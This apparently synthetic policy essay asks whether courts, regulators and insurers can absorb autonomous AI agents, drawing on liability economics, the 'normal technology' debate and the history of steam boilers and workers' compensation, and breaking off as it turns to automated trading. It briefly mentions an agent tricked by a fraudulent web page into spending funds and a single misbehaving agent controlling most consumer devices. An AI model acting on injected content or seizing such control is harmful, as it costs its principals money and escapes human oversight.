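# Can existing institutions absorb autonomous AI agents as they absorbed earlier technologies?

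## What absorption requires and why AI agents might resist it

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking many actions itself, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent keeps acting on an instruction until it finishes the job or fails. In 2026, for example, the American brokerage Robinhood lets customers connect outside AI agents to dedicated trading and credit-card accounts, which the agents use to trade and buy on their own. Each purchase involves a developer, the company that built the AI model; a deployer, the person or organisation that put the agent to work; and a principal, the one on whose behalf it acts. A Robinhood customer is usually both deployer and principal. If the agent buys the wrong shares, or a fraudulent web page tricks it into spending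 the balance, somebody has to decide who bears the loss.

That decision normally falls to an institution, meaning a lasting set of formal or informal rules together with whatever enforces them. Courts, regulators, professions and markets all qualify. Over two centuries they brought steam boilers, factories and automated trading under rules that made the harms tolerable. Absorption is the process by which institutions reduce a new technology's harms to a level society accepts while the technology stays in use, so a ban does not count. A weakness of this definition is that the people who accept a level of harm are not always the people who suffer it.

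*Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), by the economist Douglass North, describes institutions as the rules of the game in a society. It divides them into formal rules (such as statutes and contracts), informal norms (such as habits, conventions and codes of conduct) and enforcement. North pointed out that several Latin American countries adopted constitutions modelled on that of the United States but got very different results, because their norms and enforcement differed. Likewise, a law requiring every AI agent to identify itself would achieve little if nobody could check whether agents complied, or if engineers regarded disguising them as ordinary practice.

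### The five tasks

Absorption requires institutions to detect harm, tie it to someone answerable, set a standard of conduct, make breaching that standard cost more than complying with it, and revise the rules in time. No single scholar lists these five tasks in this form, but the first four grow out of the economist Steven Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, while regulation means rules that apply before harm happens, such as licences, inspections and technical standards. Shavell found that four conditions determine when a society should rely on one or the other.

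- **Who knows the risk.** The people who run an activity usually know its dangers, and the cost of precautions, better than an official does. Liability leaves the decision with them. Regulation does better where the knowledge comes from research that no single firm would pay for.
- **Who can pay.** A party that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which favours regulation.
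- **Who can escape suit.** Victims often fail to sue when a harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or has no obvious source. That also favours regulation.
- **What enforcement costs.** Courts spend money only on the cases that reach them, while inspectors have to visit careful firms along with careless ones. This favours liability.

Shavell concluded that knowledge and cost generally favour liability, that inability to pay and escape from suit favour regulation, and that a sensible system often uses both. Agents present reasons for both. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, but they cannot foresee everything an agent will do for a deployer they don't know. Some deployers are banks that can pay for the harm they cause, while others are teenagers who probably can't. A victim may never learn that an agent was involved. A regulator that wanted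 to inspect every deployer would have to cover a population closer in size to that of motorists than to that of airlines.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a firm gains $1 million by skipping a safeguard, and the authorities catch one in ten firms that do so. If the firm considers only money, it compares that gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. The penalty must therefore exceed $10 million for the safeguard to be worth keeping.

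Now suppose the firm's assets are $2 million. Whether a court orders it to pay $10 million or $50 million, it can lose only the $2 million it has. Its expected penalty is at most one tenth of that, or $200,000, and the gain from skipping the safeguard is still five times as large. (If the court can also seize the $1 million gain, the expected penalty rises only to $300,000.) Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court would award and so is only weakly deterred by liability. Larger fines would not change this, but other measures could. The authorities could catch more than half of all offenders, which would bring the expected penalty above $1 million. They could require the firm to hold more than $10 million in assets or insurance before it starts work, or make someone richer liable as well. An inspector could also refuse a licence, which does not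 depend on collecting damages from anyone.

Shavell returned to the subject in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) and showed that the form of liability matters too. Under strict liability, a firm is liable for harm it causes however much care it took. Under negligence, it is liable only if it took too little care. Suppose a firm has $2 million in assets and can buy a safeguard for $150,000 that cuts the chance of a $10 million accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The safeguard is worth its cost to society because it prevents $500,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, however, it saves the firm only 5 per cent of $2 million, or $100,000, so the firm doesn't buy it. Under negligence, buying it frees the firm from liability altogether, which saves 10 per cent of $2 million, or $200,000, so the firm does. Negligence therefore gives somewhat poorer firms a reason to take care when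 strict liability doesn't, although in this example it too fails once the firm's assets fall below $1.5 million. It also requires the court to know what proper care looks like for a machine that may be a few months old.

### How fast rules can change

The economist Oliver Williamson's *The New Institutional Economics* (2000) sorts institutions into four levels by how quickly they change. Customs, traditions, norms and religion take a hundred to a thousand years to change. Constitutions, property law, courts and bureaucracies take ten to a hundred. Governance, meaning the contracts and organisational forms that people choose within those laws, takes one to ten. Prices, wages and quantities adjust continuously. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and Williamson allowed that wars, breakdowns and financial crises occasionally cause abrupt change.

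Developers now release new models several times a year, and only prices adjust fast enough to keep up. Contracts are the next fastest to change, so the earliest rules for agents will probably be terms of service, insurance exclusions and platform policies, all drafted by companies with their own interests. Legislatures and courts adapt more slowly, and shared ideas about how other people's software ought to behave change more slowly still.

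### The case that AI is a normal technology

A slow legislature matters less if the technology also spreads slowly. The most developed argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term allows for very large effects. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They offer the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription. In their view, AI is a tool that people can and should control, and controlling it requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

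The argument rests on four stages of technological change. Invention produces methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products, and in the last stage, diffusion, whole industries reorganise around them. Benefits and harms arrive mostly at the end of this process, when people deploy a system. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. In the slides of a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists some of these factors: herding among researchers, the gap between capability and reliability, users' learning curves, safety, organisational change, and laws and norms.

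Much of the evidence is historical. Electric dynamos brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line and learn to manage workers differently. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far engineers could expand each round of road testing. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Reliability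 remains central to Narayanan and Kapoor's work on agents. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which they and their co-authors propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because it lags behind.

They base their view of institutions on the same history. They argue that races to cut corners on safety are common because companies can leave others to bear the consequences. Once regulation makes the companies bear those consequences, the race ends, as it did in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. They see a wide middle ground between approving every action an AI system takes and trusting the system entirely. It includes audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, reversible actions and "least privilege", the security principle that a program should have access only to what its task requires. For unforeseen shocks, they recommend resilience,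 meaning preparation that limits the damage when harm occurs.

The pair qualify their argument in two ways that matter a good deal for absorption. First, they acknowledge that social media did not follow the pattern. Regulators were slow, and researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms caused, whereas a crash is fairly easy to trace to a car. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Second, they say safety regulation would be harder for AI than for earlier technologies if adoption were so rapid that regulators could not intervene in time. In early 2025 they saw no example of such rapid adoption in consequential work.

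### Critics, replies and the latest position

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes that last point. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon exceeds human abilities. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor holds meetings, pays millions, hires specialists and trains its staff. A doctor who types a treatment plan into ChatGPT does none of this. The paper cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It says the medical use "mostly bypassed institutions". If that is right, it weakens the forecast about speed, and it also means that rules which apply when an organisation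 purchases, licenses or trains do not cover this kind of use.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that critics were confusing deployment with diffusion. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to only 12 per cent in 2024. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation still limited the use of chatbots in patient care. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that earlier technologies reached people gradually, which gave them time to learn, and that the instant release of AI features has removed that buffer.

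The 76 per cent and 12 per cent figures measure different things, and neither measures how often doctors act on a machine's advice. The reply is still persuasive for medicine, because a doctor can lose their licence and usually has to satisfy an insurer. It is less persuasive for a deployer with no licence, no insurer and few assets, which is the judgment-proof firm in the arithmetic above.

The dispute over adoption rests on another about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The AI Futures Project expected such a loop within two to ten years and thought it would remove most of the speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the important limits are external, because people have to test, trust and use the technology, and that no improvement in its design removes them. They added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that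 this was more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology before "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. Parts of the statement already look outdated. The two camps assumed that until strong AGI arrived AI would be mostly a tool, incapable of operating autonomously for long periods, and they did not expect it to discover new science independently by early 2029. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture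 in discrete geometry, and Claude Code, a programming agent that has written about 90 per cent of its own code. These failed forecasts about capability do less damage to the argument from diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor designed to hold even if capability rises fast.

A more awkward objection from the same reply is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. The diffusion argument could then be entirely correct even if AI belonged in a different class from electricity because it was the first technology to emulate thought rather than only assist it. This matters for absorption because, if institutions are what slow adoption, they do so only while people have to go through them to use the technology. That effect weakens if agents take over the work of the institutions themselves.

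Other critics think the answer depends on how capable AI becomes. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, holds that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology" if it advances as much as Clark expects. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, argues more narrowly that the "normal technology" thesis is a case against early laws on catastrophic harm and does not apply to laws about existing harms. Lawmakers may find this point more useful, since someone who accepts the whole thesis could still support a statute on agents next year.

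Narayanan still holds the position and has stated its exception more precisely. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, and denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October episode of The Ezra Klein Show, again argued that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies to give people a road map. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), supported the position by describing people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

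Even on the most favourable reading of the thesis, slow diffusion mainly helps with timely revision, by giving regulators years to write rules. Regulators would still need to establish who owned the agent and find the money to pay the victim. The history of social media also suggests that institutions can have years to act and still fail to do so.

### Nine features that might defeat absorption

People who doubt that institutions can cope with agents point to nine features of agents, each of which matters more for some tasks than for others. A separate case tests each feature, and steam boilers, which had few of them, are the baseline.

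| Feature | How it might defeat institutions | Where the test comes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An agent can finish a damaging run of actions before anyone notices | Automated trading |
| Action in open settings | Streets and websites throw up situations that no rule-writer listed | Robotaxis |
| Delegated action | The agent accepts the terms and pays, and the law must decide whether its principal did | Shopping agents |
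| Harm nobody intended | Many laws ask what a person meant or knew, and perhaps no person meant or knew anything | The Hugging Face breach |
| No traceable owner | Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters its developer has published | Agents without a traceable owner |
| Volume | One person with agents can file more documents than a court can read | Machine-written court filings |
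| Correlated failure | Thousands of agents built on one model can fail in the same way on the same day | Insurance |
| Change faster than rulemaking | A rule takes effect after the system it describes has gone | Regulators |
| Replacement of staff | Institutions depend on human officials, and agents may take over their work | Government |

Some of these are old problems that agents make harder. The law of negligence exists largely to deal with unintended harm, such as a boiler explosion. But agents can, without anyone intending it, do things that the law has usually treated as deliberate, such as breaking into a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss correlated failure. They imagine a single misbehaving agent in control of almost every consumer device and conclude that the concentration of power is the larger problem.

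The features also compound. A rich, well-known company that runs a very fast agent can still be deterred, because victims can find the company and the company can pay. Deterrence is harder when the agent has no traceable owner. If the chance of catching the firm that skipped its $1 million safeguard falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $100 million instead of $10 million, and few deployers own that much.

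Describing AI agents as autonomous can mislead people about who is responsible for them. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the terms people use for computational systems distort their understanding and misdirect public concern. Lists like the one above can have this effect. Every agent in the table runs on a model that some organisation built, and somebody started it, so a court that asks only what the agent did may overlook people it could hold to account.

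### The problem with a list of successes

The safety race ended in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation, but concluding from these industries alone that institutions cope is selection bias. Asbestos and leaded petrol remained legal for decades after evidence of harm emerged. British government inspectors reported in 1930 that asbestos dust was scarring the lungs of textile workers, and Britain banned the last form of asbestos in 1999. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and lead poisoning killed five workers at a New Jersey refinery the following year. The United States ended its sale for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

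Institutions failed at particular tasks with both asbestos and leaded petrol. Asbestos disease typically appears decades after exposure, when a worker may have had several employers, some of which no longer exist. By the time American courts were holding manufacturers liable in large numbers, the biggest, Johns-Manville, faced more claims than it expected to be able to pay, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Leaded petrol spread small doses through the air of whole cities, so no parent could trace a child's injury to a particular seller. This is an almost pure case of the escape from suit that Shavell describes. Governments reduced the harm from both materials by ending most of their use, so neither history counts as late absorption.

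A list of disasters would mislead in the other direction. The AI Futures Project supports its case for acting early with Covid-19, which many people in early 2020 thought too speculative to prepare for, but concedes that one could instead cite false alarms, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. Nobody has a complete list of technologies from which to calculate a success rate, but the histories do let us compare, task by task, how long each took and who suffered in the meantime. When a boiler exploded, everyone nearby knew at once, and they generally knew whose boiler it was. The harm from asbestos dust was not immediately apparent. An AI agent that empties a bank account is more like the boiler explosion, while one that quietly copies medical records for a year is more like the asbestos exposure.

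## Steam boilers and factory accidents in the United States

Boiler explosions were easy to notice and to trace, yet American institutions took about a century to bring them under control. For much of that time, nobody could say with confidence what made a boiler safe, and the owners of dangerous boilers seldom paid for the damage.

### Steamboats

Boiler explosions on steamboats and other vessels killed about 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848, by one historian's estimate. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how Congress reacted to one disaster after another. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers failed soon after it left committee. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and several states copied it. These laws had little effect because they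 covered only travel within each state, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers burst. Historians generally count this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, ran experiments that included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. They found that injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, contrary to a popular theory that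 the water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler.

Boatmen already knew that explosions were linked to low water in the boiler, but not why. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened the metal that water no longer covered. Boatmen could have learned this from the Institute's report, but only 500 copies were printed, apart from its publication in the Institute's own journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts in an edition of 10,000 copies.

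Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, a few months after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay for the work was a $5 fee from the boat owner for each visit. The law required them to examine boilers twice a year but didn't specify what to look for. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a careful one revealed little without a pressure test.

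The 1838 act also tried to deter carelessness through the courts. It treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and it exposed a boat's officers to manslaughter charges. In *United States v. Farnham* (1853), the federal circuit court for the Southern District of New York held that prosecutors under the act did not have to prove wilful misconduct by the captain, who was also responsible for the engineer's work. Victims brought few civil suits, however, partly because most owners could not have paid damages, which made them judgment-proof in the sense Shavell later described.

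The act of 1852 relied much more on inspection. It set up a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The act capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. It required an adequate supply of water to the boiler and a safety valve in a locked case, so the crew could not tamper with it. Inspectors could order repairs at any time and could license engineers and pilots. Western boat owners supported much of this because the government would now pay for inspections. They also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that an explosion counted as evidence of negligence.

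The table gives average annual rates for the western rivers, calculated from the yearly figures that Langlois and colleagues published. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1830–38 | 2.9 | 31 |
| 1839–52 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 3 |

The explosion rate was two thirds lower after the 1838 act than before it, but it had already been falling. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, and for the age and crowding of the boats, they found that the 1838 act had no measurable effect and the 1852 act had a large one. If the earlier trend had continued, boats would have averaged 0.64 explosions per 100 million person-miles from 1853 to 1860. The actual figure was about 0.24. The actual rate was 77 per cent below the projected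 rate in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it in 1860, because the projected rate was falling too. Even so, the projected rate for 1860 was higher than the actual rate for 1853, so on these figures the 1852 act brought the improvement forward by more than seven years.

On this evidence, the explosion rate fell by about four fifths before the 1852 act, and the act accounts for somewhat more than half of the drop between the last two rows of the table. Better equipment probably explains much of the rest. Owners fitted glass water gauges, stronger wrought-iron boiler heads and "doctor pumps", which fed the boiler even when the boat was at a dock. Ownership also became more concentrated, which gave each owner more reason to supervise the crew. A break in the trend at 1852 fits the data better than one two years earlier or later, which suggests that the act had an effect. But several of the devices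 spread just before 1852, so some of the act's apparent effect may be due to them, and the statistics cannot separate the two.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation did. But they did not measure the research's effect, and few boatmen saw the report for more than a decade, so it seems unlikely to have driven the early decline.

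Travel became safer per mile while explosions became more common. Traffic on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, and the same figures imply that yearly explosions rose from about 4 to 16. People at the time saw the disasters but had no mileage statistics to compare them with. The death toll is also uncertain. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the act, whereas the western-river figures imply about 240 deaths in all of 1852. A low average risk did not rule out catastrophe. In 1865, thirteen years after the act, the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed over 1,800 people, in what Carrier Management (2023) calls the largest maritime disaster in American history.

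### Boilers on land

The steamboat acts did not cover factories, where insurers acted before the federal government did. Their approach came from England, where a disastrous explosion in 1854 led to the founding of an inspection association in Manchester. An English company added insurance to inspection in 1859. In Connecticut, members of a discussion club of business and civic leaders founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866, when many people still regarded explosions as acts of God.

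The company inspected the boilers it insured. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper Fitch wrote for fellow insurance specialists in about 1916, explains the economics. In the early days a factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. About half of the premium income was spent on inspection, because it cost less than paying for explosions and because manufacturers preferred a working boiler to a payout. In 1915 inspectors recorded 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. The insurer could therefore detect a danger before it hurt anyone, and charge more or refuse cover. The company also set standards. According to HSB, as it is now called, its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers.

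All this applied only to owners who chose to buy insurance. In 1869, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported 2,500 boilers under the company's care and slight damage to one of them that month. Explosions were still frequent across the country in 1880. The Hartford company's records for that year, reprinted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions that killed 259 people and injured 555. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions. We can't tell from these figures how many explosions the company prevented, because they leave out the number of boilers in use, and careful owners were probably the most likely to buy inspection.

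On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded in the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. According to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018), the roof and four floors collapsed, trapping survivors under timber and machinery in the burning building. Fitch counted 58 dead and put the property loss at about $250,000. After another explosion in the state in 1906, a five-person Board of Boiler Rules drafted a short document that the state legislature endorsed, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The document limited cast-iron systems to 25 pounds per square inch and gave guidelines for rivets and safety plugs. In 1914 ASME produced the first edition of its Boiler Code, a detailed set of rules for building stationary boilers, and issued it in 1915.

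A professional society cannot fine anyone, so the code depended on states to write it into law. South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler law, in 2005. It was the twentieth attempt in thirty years, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Businesses that used pressure equipment had opposed the earlier bills, and supporters had no state accident statistics to answer them with, because no law required anyone to collect them. The successful bill covered boilers but left out other pressure vessels. While the legislature was considering it, an explosion killed a boiler operator named Tommy Jarvis, and his family lobbied for the bill.

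The fall in explosions on land is much harder to attribute than the fall on the rivers, because insurance, state rules and the engineers' code overlapped while boilers were also improving. The evidence for regulation is a little more direct for railway locomotives, most of which had no insurance. Their explosions had been frequent and costly. Federal regulators took control of the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers a few years before Fitch wrote, and explosions dropped noticeably in the latest year or two of figures, though that is a short period to judge from.

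### Why injured workers lost in court

Most industrial accidents did not involve boiler explosions. By 1900, accidents at work killed about 35,000 Americans a year and injured two million, according to figures cited in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001). A worker who wanted compensation generally had to sue for negligence.

Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Framing the Issues*, illustrate this with the case of Jim Hurd, a Virginia coal miner. In 1916 a piece of slate fell from the roof of a mine entryway and fatally injured him. Since the company was responsible for the roof there, its lawyers thought a court would probably find it negligent. But even a negligent employer could defend itself by arguing that the worker knew the danger when he took the job, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker's own carelessness had contributed to it. Hurd's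 brother asked for $8,000, and the family settled for $2,500.

Only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received any compensation, typically around a year's income. Lawyers took a quarter to a third of an award, and appeals could delay payment for years. The liability system was also poor value for employers. Insurers paid injured workers only 25 to 40 per cent of what they collected in liability premiums, and the rest went on litigation, administration and profit.

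### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation removed the need to argue about fault. The employer paid a fixed share of wages for any injury that arose from the job, and in return most workers gave up the right to sue for negligence. Forty-three states adopted such laws between 1911 and 1921, though some exempted farm work, domestic service and small employers. According to Fishback's overview of these laws, Mississippi was the last state to adopt one, in 1948.

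Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, compared accident payments under the two systems. Under negligence law, the families of workers killed on the job, including those who got nothing, received an average of about half a year's earnings. Under workers' compensation laws, the payments were worth between about two and eight years' earnings in most states. Across all accidents, benefits as a share of wages rose by 75 to 200 per cent.

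Many workers paid for these benefits themselves through lower wages. For each extra cent of expected benefits, hourly pay fell by about 1.7 cents in coal mining and 1 cent in the lumber industry. The drop in coal miners' pay was enough to cover their employers' entire insurance cost. Wages in the unionised building trades barely changed, probably because the unions could resist a cut.

Fishback and Kantor argue that non-union workers still gained because the laws gave them insurance they could not easily buy. The insurer Aetna would cover a doctor's accidental death for up to $10,000 but limited some coal miners to $250. Families therefore saved against accidents, which was an expensive way to insure. In a survey of 7,475 working-class households, a rise of about $7 in expected yearly benefits went with a fall of $8 to $12 in saving. If families had already been able to buy all the insurance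 they wanted, saving should have risen.

Employers got predictable costs and less conflict with their staff, and insurers got more business. Trial lawyers stood to lose, and in some states they objected. The few victims who would have won large awards also lost out. They made up between 3 and 15 per cent of cases, according to a book review from the Independent Institute.

The new laws had mixed effects on safety. One study found that they reduced fatal machinery accidents, although a later analysis of the same data could not rule out that they had no effect. In coal mining, deaths rose by about a fifth or more. Factory owners could fit guards to machines and watch sixty workers from a catwalk, but it was expensive for mine owners to watch sixty men in separate underground rooms. Miners were paid by the ton, so they could earn more by putting off propping the roof, and guaranteed compensation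 reduced their financial loss if an accident followed.

Fishback and Kantor conclude that the miners were no worse off, since they had chosen to trade safety for earnings. This assumes that each miner judged the danger correctly, and it leaves out the widows and children of miners who were killed. Making someone pay for a harm reduces it only if that person can prevent it at reasonable cost. That condition will matter for a developer who has to pay for harm done by a stranger's agent.

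### When a firm can defeat the court

Glaeser and Shleifer, two Harvard economists, offer a more general explanation of why the United States turned from private suits to regulation between 1887 and 1917. They argue that rich firms could subvert the courts, using "subvert" broadly to cover bribery and intimidation as well as delay, political pressure and better lawyers. This would explain why the country relied less on lawsuits as firms grew richer, although Shavell's argument about inability to pay implies that it should have relied on them more.

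Suppose a firm can spend $10,000 a year on a safeguard that cuts the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and an accident would do $250,000 of damage. The safeguard prevents $12,500 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, the firm will buy it if it would have to pay at least $200,000 for an accident, because 5 per cent of $200,000 is $10,000. Under negligence, a firm with the safeguard owes nothing, so buying it removes a 10 per cent chance of having to pay, and a penalty of $100,000 is enough. If an inspector catches half of the firms without the safeguard, a fine of only $20,000 is enough.

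Suppose defeating a judge or an inspector costs $300,000. The firm will pay a penalty smaller than that but fight a larger one. All three methods work for this firm. In the second column, the firm, its safeguard and the damage at stake are ten times larger, but the cost of defeating the law is the same.

| | Original firm | Firm ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $10,000 | $100,000 |
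| Damage from an accident | $250,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Smallest effective penalty: inspection | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Smallest effective penalty: negligence | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Smallest effective penalty: strict liability | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Cost of defeating a judge or inspector | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The large firm would rather spend $300,000 fighting a lawsuit than pay $1 million or more, so neither kind of lawsuit makes it buy the safeguard. An inspector's fine of $250,000 does, because paying the fine is cheaper than fighting it. With a 50 per cent chance of having to pay, the firm faces an expected cost of $125,000 if it goes without the safeguard.

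In the model, a firm of size *S* pays *SC* for the safeguard. Its chance of an accident is *P*₁ without the safeguard and *P*₂ with it, and the inspector catches a violation with probability *p*. The smallest penalties that would get the firm to install the safeguard are *SC*/*p* for inspection, *SC*/*P*₁ for negligence and *SC*/(*P*₁ − *P*₂) for strict liability. All three rise with *S*. Inspection needs the smallest penalty as long as the inspector is more likely to catch a missing safeguard than a firm without one is to have an accident (*p* > *P*₁).

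Regulation wastes money because the inspector cannot tell which firms benefit from the safeguard and makes all of them buy it. Strict liability avoids this waste, so it works better than regulation while courts are hard to subvert. Regulation also fails once the firm is more than fifteen times its original size. Even the inspector's smallest effective fine then exceeds $300,000, and nothing works unless society shrinks the firm or makes public officials harder to subvert. Glaeser and Shleifer interpret trust-busting and civil service reform as attempts to do these two things.

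The result depends on when the firm spends money on influence. In the example, it spends nothing until it faces a penalty. If it had to spend the $300,000 in advance, it would do better to buy the $100,000 safeguard and avoid liability for negligence. The 2001 version of the paper assumes for simplicity that the firm spends in advance, which fits badly with the penalties the paper derives.

The historical evidence is also mixed. Fishback (2006) reports in *The Irony of Reform* that he and Kantor found little or no documented bribery of judges or juries in workplace negligence cases. A search of *The New York Times* for 1900 to 1910 found seven cases of judges charged with bribery or corruption, only two of which could be related to workplaces. Delay and hard bargaining over settlements were probably more common. Large coal companies also influenced regulation, narrowing the safety laws and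 weakening their enforcement. States with larger factories adopted factory safety laws earlier, as the model predicts, but often enforced them poorly. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* disagrees with Glaeser and Shleifer, arguing that private interests can subvert both courts and regulators, so neither is always better.

Steamboat owners escaped liability because they couldn't pay damages, while railways and steel mills could escape it because they had the money to fight claims. AI agents may present both problems, since a deployer can be a teenager and the developer one of the richest companies in the world.

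### Old institutions and new ones

Absorption took decades in each case. The steamboat act that worked came 28 years after the first federal bill. The engineers issued their first boiler code 48 years after the Hartford company was founded, and South Carolina passed a boiler law 91 years after that code. Glaeser and Shleifer regard the turn to regulation as efficient, but concede that it came years and possibly decades after firms had grown large enough to justify it. They suggest that it was delayed because the courts' failures did not at first affect enough voters.

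Institutions created after the accidents began also did much of the work of making boilers and factories safer. When steamboats first exploded, the country had no federal steamboat inspectorate, boiler insurer, national society of mechanical engineers or workers' compensation system. In 1820, the existing institutions for making steam power safe were mainly courts and state legislatures, which did rather badly on their own.

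One can reply that the new institutions grew out of old ones. Congress created the inspectorate, businessmen who knew the English example founded the Hartford company, and engineers who already met as a profession to discuss screw threads wrote the boiler code. State legislatures passed the compensation laws with the support of employers, workers and established insurers. On this view, a society's institutions include its ability to create new ones, so a country with courts, insurers and engineers is well placed to deal with AI agents.

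The reply is right about where these bodies came from, and their history is a good reason not to treat the lack of an agency for AI agents as proof of failure. But existing institutions were sometimes reluctant to make room for new ones. The courts struck down New York's first compulsory compensation law, and the state had to amend its constitution before it could pass another. Congress also tried to rely on existing institutions. In 1838 it had federal judges appoint inspectors and left the punishment of careless owners largely to private suits, but in 1852 it had to create an inspection service.

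## Automated trading after the Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Regulators responded to the Flash Crash much faster than Congress had responded to steamboat explosions, which continued for decades before it passed an effective law. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within half an hour. Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, approved the first new safeguard. The SEC, the exchanges and the clearing houses already existed, and the exchanges could build new rules into the computers that match buyers with sellers. The rules had to be automated because people could not react quickly enough to enforce them by hand.

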